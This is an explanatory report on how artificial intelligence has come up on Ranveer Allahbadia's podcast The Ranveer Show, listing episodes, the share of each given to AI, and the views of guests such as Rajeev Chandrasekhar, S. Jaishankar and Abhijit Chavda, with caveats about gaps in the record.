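# Artificial intelligence on Ranveer Allahbadia's The Ranveer Show: episodes, guests and views

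## The show and its episodes on AI

The Ranveer Show is a long-form Indian interview podcast that Ranveer Allahbadia hosts in English and Hindi. Allahbadia, known online as BeerBiceps, was born in Mumbai in 1993. He started on YouTube in 2015 with videos about bodybuilding and self-improvement, and later co-founded Monk Entertainment, a talent agency and digital marketing firm. The podcast seems to date from 2019, the year given in the listing of its English feed, Allahbadia's *The Ranveer Show* (2019). Rephonic's *The Ranveer Show*, a podcast database entry, gives the show's age as six years and its pace as two episodes a week.

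The show's guests come from many fields. The 2023 archive of its website (BeerBiceps, 2023) has write-ups of conversations with the cricketer Muralitharan, the astrophysicist Annapurni Subramaniam, the former minister Milind Deora and a practitioner of tantra. Film actors, economists and astrologers also appear regularly. Podnews' *The Ranveer Show*, a directory page, gives the podcast an average of 4.7 from 22,073 ratings on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and two smaller apps. The number of ratings is a poor measure of audience size because it leaves out most listeners and everyone who watches on YouTube.

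### Where AI came up

The closest thing to an official list of AI episodes is a tag on the show's website. BeerBiceps files three write-ups under it, two of conversations with the commentator Abhijit Chavda and one of a conversation with Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a government minister. The tag is incomplete, since it omits BeerBiceps' *BEWARE* (2024), the write-up of an episode with Saket Modi, who works in cybersecurity, even though its title includes "Artificial Intelligence Attacks".

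Show notes, the descriptions published with each episode, are a better guide, and they usually include a list of timed chapters. Here, an "AI chapter" is one whose title names artificial intelligence. *Explore every episode of the podcast The Ranveer Show*, from the aggregator My Podcast Data, reproduces the notes for parts of 2023 and 2024. Allahbadia's English listing has them for late October 2024. For the Hindi show, The Ranveer Show's *Kevin Pietersen X BeerBiceps* (2026) covers two weeks of March and April 2026, and Allahbadia's *The Ranveer Show हिंदी* covers mid-May to June.

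The table below lists episodes whose notes or write-up by the show mention AI. This leaves out some episodes on related topics, such as the August 2023 episode with political commentator Tehseen Poonawalla (TRS 331), which had a chapter on quantum computing in India, and the May 2025 episode with neurosurgeon Alok Sharma about brain chips. AI may well have come up in both, but the published notes and titles don't mention it.

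| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Number | AI time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 April 2023 | Abhijit Chavda | Physicist and geopolitics commentator | Not given | No times; three of eight headings in the write-up | Write-up |
| 8 June 2023 | Abhijit Iyer-Mitra | Security analyst | TRS 310 | About 5% of the episode | AI chapter |
| 16 June 2023 | S. Jaishankar | External affairs minister | TRS 314 | 2 min 50 s, about 7% | AI chapter |
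| 24 June 2023 | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | Minister of state for skill development and entrepreneurship | TRS 316 | About 11% of the episode | AI chapter; write-up |
| About 19 September 2023 (estimate) | Abhijit Chavda | As above | TRS 341 | No times | Write-up |
| By 13 January 2024 | Saket Modi | Cybersecurity professional | Not given | No times; six of twelve headings in the write-up | Write-up |
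| 22 August 2024 | S. Somanath | Chairman, Indian Space Research Organisation | TRS 435 | 9 min 5 s, about 9% (with robotics) | AI chapter |
| 23 October 2024 | Bryan Johnson | Entrepreneur experimenting with anti-ageing | Not given | 7 min 36 s, 9–10% (with genetic engineering) | AI chapter |
| 25 October 2024 | Mary Lee | Chinese social media personality | Not given | 2 min 27 s, about 2% (with flying cars) | AI chapter |
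| 27 March 2026 | Ansh Mehra | AI educator | Hindi 483 | Whole episode, 1 h 25 min | AI chapters; notes |
| 22 May 2026 | Niraj Rai | Geneticist | Hindi 506 | 2 min 44 s, about 3% (with genetic engineering) | AI chapter |
| 2 June 2026 | Sanjay Kathuria | Personal finance expert | Hindi 508 | 3 min 34 s, about 3% | AI chapter |
| June 2026 | Basesh Gala | Angel investor and business coach | Not given | No chapter list | Notes |

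That makes thirteen episodes and twelve guests, since Chavda appears twice. His second episode, *Quantum Computing, Aliens & Future Tech With Abhijit Chavda*, is numbered TRS 341 but has no date, so the date given here is an inference. The BeerBiceps write-up, in which Allahbadia announces a conversation about "quantum computing, AI, and what it all means", is next to the one for TRS 342 in the 2023 archive. In August 2023 the show came out almost every Tuesday and Friday, and it reached TRS 336 on Friday 1 September. If it kept to that schedule, TRS 341 came out on Tuesday 19 September.

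Quantum computing, the headline subject of that episode, is a separate technology from AI. It uses quantum states of matter to solve certain problems faster than ordinary computers can. The show tends to group the two as future technology, so an episode with one in its title often covers some of the other.

The Modi episode had more AI terms than any other English episode in the table. Its write-up has headings for GPT and large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), machine learning, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Superintelligence, the step beyond that, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Another heading covers deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made with AI to show a person saying or doing something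 they did not. The last of the six headings covers the next five years of ChatGPT. A chatbot that someone uses as a friend or romantic partner is called an AI companion.

AI came up in somewhat different contexts each year. In 2023 it came up mostly with ministers and people who talk about security and geopolitics, and in 2024 alongside space, longevity and Chinese technology. The 2026 episodes focus heavily on money and work. The title of Mehra's episode is a call for listeners to multiply their income, and Kathuria's AI chapter describes job losses as inevitable. These differences may not reflect a change over time, because the 2023 and 2024 episodes appear to come from the English show and the 2026 episodes all come from the Hindi one. The Hindi show may always have covered careers more.

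### How much of an episode goes to AI

Each percentage in the table is a chapter's length divided by the episode's length. A chapter's length is the time from its own timestamp to the next one. For example, Jaishankar's AI chapter runs from 21:45 to 24:35, which is 170 seconds. The episode lasts about 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, so the chapter's share is about 7%.

Among guests who came to talk about something else, Chandrasekhar has the highest share, at 11%, and Mary Lee the lowest, at 2%. The timed chapters run from about two and a half minutes to just over nine. That is long enough for a few questions and answers but not for much of an argument, so a short remark from one of these conversations may not be a guest's considered position on AI, even if it is reported as one in the news.

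The measure probably overstates the time spent on AI in several chapters, because they also cover other subjects. Somanath's nine minutes cover "Artificial intelligence and robotics", and Johnson's seven and a half include genetic engineering. The measure can also understate the time, because a guest can talk about AI in a chapter whose heading doesn't mention it.

Mehra's whole conversation was about AI, but only seven of the episode's chapters have "AI" in the title. Together they last 38 minutes 21 seconds, or 45% of the running time. Counting only those chapters would leave out one that compares the AI systems Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the table gives the episode's full length.

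The timestamps are not very reliable either. In the notes for TRS 438, from August 2024, a chapter at 48:10 comes before one at 46:40. In the Hindi feed, the chapters for a March 2026 episode with the former journalist Anirudhya Mitra end at 1:58:36, but the audio lasts 1 hour 47 minutes. Most likely, someone wrote the chapter list for the YouTube video and the audio version was cut differently. An error of that size could turn a true 7% into 6% or 8%, which is too small a difference to make Jaishankar's episode one about AI.

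The two Hindi listings from 2026 contain sixteen episodes that run about 23 hours 40 minutes in total. AI appears in the notes for four of them. Discussion of AI took up about 91 minutes, or a little over 6% of the total, counting all of Mehra's episode and the chapters with Rai and Kathuria. Mehra's episode accounts for 85 of those minutes, and without it the share drops to about half of one percent. The rest of the running time covers cricket, cinema, history, religion, marriage and money.

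### Gaps in the record

The table gives a minimum number of episodes on AI, and the actual number is probably higher. My Podcast Data lists TRS 426, 435 and 438 from the summer of 2024, but the entry before those is TRS 336, from September 2023. The Modi episode falls in that gap, and can be traced only because the website published a write-up. The table has no episodes from the five months after October 2024.

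The evidence for 2025 is mostly episode titles. PodM8, another directory, lists twenty English episodes between 12 April and 24 June 2025, and none has AI in its title. This is weak evidence that the episodes didn't discuss AI. Somanath's title is about aliens, Mars and black holes, and Johnson's is about becoming immortal, but both episodes included several minutes on AI. A search by title would also have missed the episodes with Mary Lee, Rai, Kathuria and Gala, and even Chavda's TRS 341. The lack of AI episodes is easier to believe for September and October 2025, because the five entries for those weeks in PodcastAI's *The Ranveer Show* are documentaries and vlogs, on subjects such as the Punjab floods and Durga Puja in Kolkata.

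The table's biggest gap is the Hindi show. No episode in the table from before March 2026 is identifiably from that show, which had passed 480 episodes by then. The table also has nothing from either show after June 2026. Sixteen episodes make a small sample, but if one in four is close to typical, two episodes a week would produce about twenty-five a year that at least mention AI, while the table has four.

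Episode numbers can also be misleading. The English show celebrated its 500th podcast on 6 June 2025, yet Mehra's episode, nearly ten months later, is number 483. The Hindi and English shows must have separate counts, so "TRS 483" could mean two different conversations, and the table therefore marks the Hindi ones. Directories disagree on the total number of episodes. Rephonic lists 210 and PodM8 lists 330, while Allahbadia released an episode in June 2025 called "900 Podcasts Later...".

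Finally, the notes can mention a topic without recording what anyone thinks about it. The Modi write-up reports that the two men discussed deepfakes and general intelligence, but gives no opinion from either of them. BeerBiceps' *Abhijit Chavda UNFILTERED* (2023), on the April 2023 episode, prints long passages in quotation marks but often doesn't attribute them. One speaker says he is "like a kid who wants to explore and learn" about AI, which could be Chavda but sounds at least as much like the host. The text also has "neutral network" where the speaker must have said "neural network", so the quotations are at best loose transcriptions. Only the recording can establish the exact wording.

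## Government guests and a security analyst on AI

Four guests in the table came from government or security commentary. Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, S. Jaishankar and Rajeev Chandrasekhar appeared within about two weeks of each other in June 2023, and S. Somanath followed in August 2024. Only Chandrasekhar's answers on AI can be traced. For the other three, the show notes give the topic but not the answer. Allahbadia's exact questions are missing for all four, so the chapter titles are the best guide to what he asked.

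### Rajeev Chandrasekhar

Chandrasekhar was an engineer and entrepreneur before he went into politics. Besides his skills post, he was minister of state at the ministry of electronics and IT, which handles AI policy. As a minister of state, he ranked below a cabinet minister, although the show notes describe him as one.

His first AI chapter, "Artificial Intelligence", starts at 46:19 and lasts about five and a half minutes. In the episode's write-up, BeerBiceps' *Hon’ble Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (2023), he calls AI "a kinetic enabler of India's economy", presumably meaning that it would set growth in motion. He also says India could lead the world in "AI invocation", probably a mishearing of "AI innovation". He adds that AI could do harm and that he has seen it happen, but the write-up includes no example.

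His answer to the danger was to regulate AI through "the prism of user harm". People could build whatever they wanted as long as it didn't hurt its users. A rule like this depends on what a product does to someone, not on how powerful the underlying system is or how a company trained it. That leaves developers a lot of freedom, but regulators may have to wait for the harm to appear, and some of the people harmed are not users. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake may never have used the software that made it.

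Chandrasekhar reasoned similarly about other technologies in the episode. He said the government could not fight cryptocurrency, but that it would create chaos without some rules. He defended India's ban on the video game PUBG by saying that its servers were abroad and that it exchanged data without users' consent, and he denied any geopolitical motive. The PUBG case suggests that "user harm" is a looser test than it sounds, since the government could use it to justify banning a product.

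India has since adopted the IT Rules 2026, which fit his approach fairly well. They regulate what AI produces and leave people free to build the systems. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, said on its technology podcast that the rules' deadlines for removing content are the strictest in the world, with two hours for deepfakes. In May 2026, TRM, a smaller podcast producer, gave the limit as three hours and said that labels on AI-generated media are now mandatory. The two figures may refer to different kinds of content.

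The second AI chapter, "Why Artificial Intelligence wasn't introduced in India", starts at 53:41 and lasts a little over two minutes. Indian companies and researchers were already using AI, so Allahbadia was most likely asking why India hadn't produced anything like ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released about seven months earlier.

BeerBiceps puts all of Chandrasekhar's AI remarks under one heading, so it's unclear which of them answered this question. The most likely answer is his passage about what AI requires. He said AI "is not just an idea" because it also needs datasets and computing power. He also said "it requires millions", by which he probably meant money. He thought things were now falling into place because large amounts of data had become available. He also recommended *Genius Makers*, a book about how AI started.

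If that was his answer, he was blaming a shortage of resources, not talent. That reasonably explains why India was behind, but it is a weaker argument that India was about to catch up. He said data, computing power and money were all necessary, and more data does not provide the other two.

The government has since worked on those shortages through its India AI Mission programme. India also hosted an international AI summit in 2026. According to Carnegie India, a think tank, the summit's two main outcomes were a charter on sharing AI resources more widely and a platform called MAITRI. MAITRI is meant to connect governments and researchers to the basic components of AI, so that each country doesn't have to start from scratch.

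Chandrasekhar had made a much bolder claim earlier in the conversation, while discussing how to reverse the brain drain. He said India was the "center of gravity" for the internet, semiconductors and AI. He cited some people laid off by Google and Meta who had told him they wanted to come home, and a semiconductor expert working at Tesla who had set up two startups in Bangalore. This suggests that some skilled people were interested in India, but it falls far short of showing that India was the centre of the AI industry. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a chapter, half an hour later, on why India didn't have AI.

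It looks no better in late 2026. In Business Today's *India risks becoming a ‘digital colony’ without its own AI foundations* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, urged students to develop AI systems that India controls. Raghavan has a commercial interest in that argument, but a country at the centre of the industry would have little reason to worry about becoming a digital colony.

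The write-up has nothing from Chandrasekhar on AI and jobs, which is surprising for a minister responsible for skills. He may have discussed the subject in the parts of the conversation that BeerBiceps left out.

### S. Jaishankar

Jaishankar was foreign minister when he came on the show and still held the post in December 2026. According to the episode notes for The Ranveer Show's *Foreign Minister Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2023), he discussed the role of AI and quantum computing in geopolitics. The episode's AI chapter, "Role of Artificial Intelligence", is shorter than the quantum computing chapter right after it, which lasts nearly four and a half minutes.

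AI was a topic, but what Jaishankar said about it isn't known. The show's write-up, BeerBiceps' *Foreign Minister Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2023), has the same sentence about AI and quantum computing, but quotes him only on his career, diplomacy, the brain drain and young people.

The notes also describe the episode as "co-presented" by MyGovIndia, the government's platform for communicating with citizens. They give no details of the arrangement, so it is unclear whether MyGov paid for the episode, suggested topics or saw the questions in advance. The government was at least helping to present an interview with one of its own ministers, and it had an interest in how he came across. Anything he said about Indian policy would still be good evidence of the government's position, but the interview is a poor test of that position because the host had less reason to challenge him.

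The chapter lists give some support to this reading. My Podcast Data's notes for Chandrasekhar's episode don't credit MyGov, and that episode includes a nine-minute chapter called "Criticism towards the current government". Jaishankar's episode has no equivalent chapter. The closest is two minutes on "Current Challenges", and the write-up's section of that name covers the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the need to attract business. "Our job is to market India", Jaishankar said there. His episode is also much shorter, which could explain the difference.

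Jaishankar has spoken about AI many times since, and those remarks are better documented. But his views may have been different in June 2023, when ChatGPT was still new.

In October 2024 Jaishankar told an economic conference in Delhi that demographics, connectivity and AI would change the global order. Binu Mathew's report of the talk was headlined *Jaishankar cautions ‘AI is just as dangerous as nuclear weapons’. Here’s why*. Two years later Jaishankar seemed to find that comparison inadequate. According to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster NDTV, he said AI is difficult to compare with other technologies, even nuclear technology, because it has so many applications and will affect so many people.

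He has also called for regulation, in stronger terms over time. In October 2025 he wanted a "balanced approach" with effective safeguards for people online, according to *EAM S Jaishankar Calls for Balanced Approach of Governance of AI* (2025) from the government broadcaster News On AIR. By October 2026 he was asking for robust regulation and clear accountability in how AI is developed, as Business Today's *‘AI is mother of all technologies’* (2026) reports. Accountability in development goes further than Chandrasekhar's test, which applied to the harm a finished product does to its users.

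Jaishankar has been more cautious about AI in diplomacy itself, the subject closest to Allahbadia's chapter. In NDTV's *Projection, Not Always Prognostication*, a report on a talk at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, he says that AI tools are useful to diplomats but can't yet predict intent. He had described a similar skill in himself in 2023, when he and Allahbadia were talking about intuition, not AI. He said he spent much of his time reading people and looking for patterns in them, and that with experience he could tell what they would ask before they asked it.

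The most recent speeches by Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, have been about national strength. In November 2026 he described domestic economic programmes such as Atmanirbhar Bharat, the government's self-reliance campaign, as "the building blocks of a foreign policy", according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) covers a speech on 3 December in which he argued that AI would make both national capabilities and reliable foreign partners crucial. He met Tino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer of the American AI company Anthropic, the same day, and they discussed possible collaborations, according to Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi* (2026).

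### S. Somanath and Abhijit Iyer-Mitra

The episode with Somanath, then head of India's space agency, has a nine-minute chapter on AI and robotics. It is the longest chapter in the episode, almost a minute longer than the one on aliens, the first subject in the title. His view of AI is unknown, as is how much of the chapter covers AI rather than robotics. He could easily have spent most of it on robotics, since a space agency's landers and rovers have to work where there is nobody to operate them.

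The next chapter is two minutes on space warfare, followed by just under two minutes on China. This order is weak evidence that Somanath saw AI as a military technology, because the conversation changes subject every few minutes and the chapter before AI is about asteroids. Allahbadia may just have moved on to the next question on his list.

Iyer-Mitra's episode is mainly about his travels in North Korea, China and Syria. The notes for an earlier appearance, in May 2023, list security and defence, foreign policy and food among his areas of expertise. In the travel episode, the chapter "Future of AI" starts at 26:10 and lasts four minutes. The next chapter, "Future technologies of the world", lasts nearly five minutes and may have continued the discussion. Again, only the topic is known. The description in that episode's notes doesn't mention AI, and its only remark about technology is that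 technology and capitalism helped South Korea's economy pull far ahead of North Korea's.

The chapter before "Future of AI" is called "Fake Media Narratives", so the conversation may have turned to AI through deepfakes or propaganda. Given the guest's background, it may just as plausibly have done so through weapons. The title "Future of AI" suggests that Allahbadia asked for a forecast, but without the guest's answer, no forecast can be checked against later events.

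### Opportunity, weapon, job threat or danger

Chandrasekhar and Jaishankar both treat AI as important to India's future, but for different reasons. On the show, Chandrasekhar talked about economic growth and expected India to do well. Jaishankar's later speeches are about power between countries, and he presents AI capability as something India needs to cope with an uncertain world. The difference may reflect their jobs as much as their opinions, and may also reflect the three years between the remarks.

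Both men also see AI as dangerous, though neither is on record describing a danger from AI itself, such as a system that escapes human control. Chandrasekhar was worried about harm to users, which he thought regulation could prevent. Jaishankar's nuclear comparisons sound more alarming, but in 2026 he explained them by how widely people will use AI and how many it will affect.

None of the four has a documented answer from the show about AI and the military. Somanath and Iyer-Mitra are the most likely to have given one, Somanath because of the space warfare chapter and Iyer-Mitra because of his career in security analysis.

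The record on jobs is almost as thin. Jaishankar told Allahbadia that people no longer commit to one job for a lifetime, but he was explaining why Indians move abroad and come back. His clearest statement about AI and work was in the October 2025 speech, where he said that AI would "change work habits", which could mean anything from new office software to mass unemployment.

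## Other guests on AI's future, and Allahbadia's own hopes and fears

BeerBiceps published more of Abhijit Chavda's April 2023 conversation about AI than of any government guest's. Chavda is a theoretical physicist, but Allahbadia invites him to talk about many other subjects. My Podcast Data lists episodes in which he explains the atomic bomb (August 2023), the wars in the Middle East (May 2024), and Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan (June 2024). In the April write-up, Allahbadia thanks Chavda because the podcast "has grown a lot because of him", so he seems unlikely to question Chavda very hard.

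Where the write-up doesn't name the speaker, explanations of how a technology works more likely came from Chavda, since explaining it was his role in the episode. The forecasts and worries could have come from either man.

### Chavda's 2023 conversation about AI

The explanation of the technology is roughly right. People wanted machines that could reproduce human thought, so they built neural networks, modelled on the brain's network of cells. Developers feed a network data until it picks up the pattern and can make statistical predictions. The comparison with the brain is loose, though. An artificial neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and training changes the numbers in it a little at a time until the predictions improve.

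The explanation of why ChatGPT got better is weaker. According to BeerBiceps, one speaker said the main difference between versions was the amount of training data. More data helps, but developers also build larger networks and use more computing power. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which made it far more useful without much extra text. The speaker was closer to the truth when he attributed ChatGPT's success to enough money and the right people. Rajeev Chandrasekhar gave Allahbadia a similar explanation two months later.

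The most specific hope in the conversation is about medicine. The argument is that doctors prescribe antibiotics too freely, so bacteria become resistant, but AI could search for new drug molecules much faster than people can, and new antibiotics should follow soon. The claim about faster searching is well supported. In 2020, researchers at MIT had already used machine learning to identify halicin, a compound that killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory. The timing is more doubtful, because a company still has to show in trials that a new drug is safe and works in people, and AI does much less to shorten that stage.

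The main fear is about jobs. One speaker says he had expected robots to be the powerful technology, but chatbots "suddenly appeared", and he thinks many creative professions will be replaced by the end of the decade, which is still about four years away. He was right about the order of events, since chatbots reached writers and illustrators well before robots reached most manual workers. But AI can do much of a profession's work without replacing the profession, and he doesn't explain which he means.

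He also worries that an "evil person" could get hold of the technology. The example in the write-up is a robot dog that has limited intelligence of its own, but that someone could program to act as a "terminator". The danger in that example comes from the person giving the instructions. Like Chandrasekhar and Jaishankar, the speakers don't describe an AI that turns on people by itself.

The conversation comes closest to machine consciousness in a remark that AI sometimes answers as if it were self-aware. People were discussing this at the time. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and wanted to be alive. The speaker is fairly sceptical, and says people asked the right questions and "gaslighted" the AI into showing human traits. That explanation of the answers is reasonable, because a chatbot learns from text that people wrote, which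 is full of their feelings, and can produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, its answers are poor evidence that it isn't conscious.

Another claim is that some technology is off-limits to civilians, so there may be more advanced AI that the public doesn't know about. This is partly true, because the leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. But the word "civilians" suggests the speaker was thinking of secret military systems, and he gives no evidence for those.

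One speaker also claims that the Covid vaccines used abroad killed more people than the virus did. This is badly wrong, because the virus killed millions of people and the vaccines prevented millions more deaths. The write-up includes no objection from the other man. BeerBiceps may have cut one, but if Allahbadia let the claim pass, he probably didn't test the forecasts about AI very hard either, which is a reason to be careful with them.

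### Quantum computing and AI

Chavda's second AI episode, TRS 341, was mainly about quantum computing. Allahbadia calls the conversation "absolutely mind-blowing" at the start of the BeerBiceps write-up. As early as 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked the development of superintelligence to growth in computing power, including growth from quantum technology. The steps below give the usual form of the argument connecting quantum computing to AI, not Chavda's own words.

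The argument starts from the quantum bit, or qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 qubits need about a quadrillion. A machine that works on all those numbers together should be enormously powerful. Because AI improves with computing power, quantum computers should make AI enormously more capable, and it could then cure diseases or design new materials.

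The first step is correct, but the second is misleading. Measuring 50 qubits gives a single string of 50 zeros and ones, not a quadrillion answers. A quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out and right ones become more likely, and researchers know how to do that only for certain kinds of problem.

The size of the advantage also depends on the problem. Quantum computers have a huge advantage over the best known ordinary methods for breaking a large number into its prime factors, which is why they threaten much of today's encryption. Their advantage is smaller for finding one marked item in an unsorted list. With a million items, an ordinary computer needs about 500,000 checks on average, while a quantum computer needs about 800 steps. Each of those steps is likely to be much slower, so the saving in time could be far smaller than the saving in steps.

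Training a large AI model means passing huge amounts of text through a network and adjusting billions of numbers, which doesn't look much like either problem. Just loading that much ordinary data into a quantum computer could use up the time saved. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023 on ordinary chips.

A more careful version of the argument treats the quantum computer as a tool that AI can use. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, define quantum AI as "artificial intelligence with access to quantum computational resources". They expect it to bring extremely precise sensing, realistic simulation of complex natural phenomena, secure communication, and solutions to some mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve efficiently. The article is a forecast, and Neven has a stake in the idea because he founded Google's quantum computing laboratory.

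The simulation claim is probably the strongest of these. Molecules follow quantum rules, and ordinary computers struggle to calculate the behaviour of some of them exactly. A good enough quantum computer could do those calculations, and an AI system could learn from the results. That would help with the drug discovery that came up in Chavda's April episode, but it is no reason to expect a quantum computer to make a chatbot wiser or turn AI into superintelligence.

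### Founders, technologists and spiritual teachers

AI educator Ansh Mehra's episode has a title about multiplying income, and Sanjay Kathuria's AI chapter has one about inevitable job losses. Both could be true, because someone who learns to use AI early may earn more even while the total number of jobs falls, although that advantage will shrink as other people learn the same skills. But titles are written to attract listeners, and these two don't establish what either guest predicted or whether Allahbadia disagreed. Mehra also benefits if more people want to learn about AI.

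The other technologists and founders, including Saket Modi, have no traceable opinions on AI from the show. The conversations with Bryan Johnson and Niraj Rai each covered AI and genetic engineering in the same chapter, so they may have focused more on changing the human body than on computers.

Some guests covered topics where AI and automation could easily have come up, but the notes don't show whether they did. In August 2023, Tehseen Poonawalla spent more than 11 minutes on how to create employment in India. In July 2024, the property developer Niranjan Hiranandani's episode had a chapter of more than five minutes on technology in real estate. But Allahbadia seems to have treated AI as a question about the future and employment as a political one, especially in 2023.

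This section omits the technology entrepreneur Varun Mayya, the author Rajiv Malhotra and the spiritual teacher Sadhguru, who have no confirmed AI discussion on The Ranveer Show and are not guests in the episodes that My Podcast Data lists. Mayya discussed AI on another Indian podcast, The Neon Show, in the episode *Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss*.

Sadhguru also talked about AI in a February 2025 interview with the YouTuber Khalid Al Ameri in Dubai. According to a summary on the audio service rova (2025), he imagined machines freeing people from mechanical work so that they could concentrate on what really matters to them. The idea is attractive, but people also rely on mechanical work for their wages, so whether they would feel free without it depends on who gets the money that the machines make.

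Among the spiritual guests who did appear, Gauranga Das, a monk who trained as an engineer at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, comes closest to the subject. His July 2023 episode has a 50-second chapter called "Technological Development", followed by a 15-minute one on the Age of Kali, which in Hindu tradition is the present age of moral decline. He may have been describing technology as part of that decline, and he may not have discussed AI at all. The notes for his return in June 2024 list the new generation's life with technology among the topics, but again don't mention AI.

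No discussion of AI companions has turned up with any guest. Nor has any guest's opinion on deepfakes or superintelligence.

### How Allahbadia raises the subject

In 2023 Allahbadia tended to bring up AI and quantum computing together. Across Jaishankar's and Chandrasekhar's episodes, the AI chapters total 10 minutes 36 seconds and the quantum computing chapters 10 minutes 37 seconds.

The even split is odd for June 2023, when millions of people were already using ChatGPT and hardly anyone had used a quantum computer for anything practical. A listener could easily have concluded that the two technologies were equally close to changing everyday life.

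Allahbadia, rather than his guests, probably introduced quantum computing, since his interviews with a diplomat, a technology minister and a political commentator all had a chapter on it within about two months. Poonawalla's chapter lasted about a minute and a half, and according to the notes he argued that India should start working towards quantum computing. There was good reason to ask about it that summer, because India's cabinet had approved a National Quantum Mission in April.

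The habit seems to have faded after Chavda's September episode. In January 2024 the two men had "more of a fun conversation", according to The Ranveer Show's notes, and got on to quantum mechanics "because why not". Later chapter titles pair AI with robotics, genetic engineering or flying cars. By 2026 AI also appears on its own, as something that affects people's income. Allahbadia may have stopped treating AI as a distant technology once his listeners were using it, but too many episodes are missing to be sure.

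Spirituality is the other subject he raises with scientists. S. Somanath's episode has more than four minutes on "the spiritual part of being a scientist", and the neurosurgeon Alok Sharma's episode, from August 2023, has nearly five on neuroscience and spirituality. None of the chapter titles mentions machine consciousness, though it would be a natural topic for a host with those interests.

### Allahbadia's own views

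Allahbadia's questions about the future of AI show that he finds the subject interesting, or thinks his audience will, but not what he believes about it. His stated beliefs are much harder to find than his questions, and no hope or fear about AI can be quoted as definitely his.

The best candidates for Allahbadia's own hopes and fears are in the unattributed parts of the April 2023 write-up. One speaker is "eager to know how it works and the impact it will have on society", which sounds more like the host than the expert. The fear about creative professions could also be Allahbadia's, since he works in one. Surprise at chatbots fits an interested outsider better than someone who studies technology. But Chavda also makes videos, and ChatGPT surprised plenty of experts.

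Allahbadia sounds more excited than worried in his introductions. The notes for Chavda's August 2023 episode on J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, describe it as "one of the most interesting yet disturbing podcasts for me to record". The AI and quantum episode with Chavda, probably from about six weeks later, was described only as "mind-blowing". If Allahbadia chose those words himself, he found the history of nuclear weapons more disturbing than the future of AI.

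Allahbadia may not have chosen the words in his episode notes. The notes for two episodes with the spiritual writer Rajarshi Nandy, in June and July 2024, end with the same first-person sentences about how much Allahbadia learns from him, evidently copied from one to the other. An assistant could have written the original text, so a single enthusiastic adjective is weak evidence of what Allahbadia thinks.

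Allahbadia asked two ministers and a security analyst about AI in June 2023, but neither of the two solo episodes he released that month has a chapter on AI or any other technology. Without a guest, those episodes might have shown his own views more clearly. One is about his three heartbreaks. The other gives seven lessons he wishes he had known at 20, on subjects such as rejection, discomfort and being "the right amount of evil".

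He had another opportunity around the middle of 2024, when the journalist Smita Prakash interviewed him for ANI Podcast's *SHOCKING Truth About Influencers, Podcasting Future & Brand Building*. They discussed the future of podcasting and of India's creator economy, both of which AI could change greatly, but AI appears in none of the 28 chapter titles. Allahbadia responded to critics who say he oversimplifies, and explained how he tries to make topics relatable and easy to understand. That aim may explain why he asks broad questions about AI, such as what its role or future will be. Such questions are easy to follow, but they let guests answer in generalities.

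There is no clear evidence that Allahbadia uses AI to make the show. The notes from 2023 and 2024 advertise his meditation app, Level SuperMind, and later a podcasting course, but don't describe either as an AI product. The write-ups contain mistakes that speech-recognition software, a kind of AI, often makes, such as "neutral network" for "neural network" and the statement that AI is "all about data and static", where the speaker presumably said "statistics". However, a person typing up the recording could have misheard the same words.
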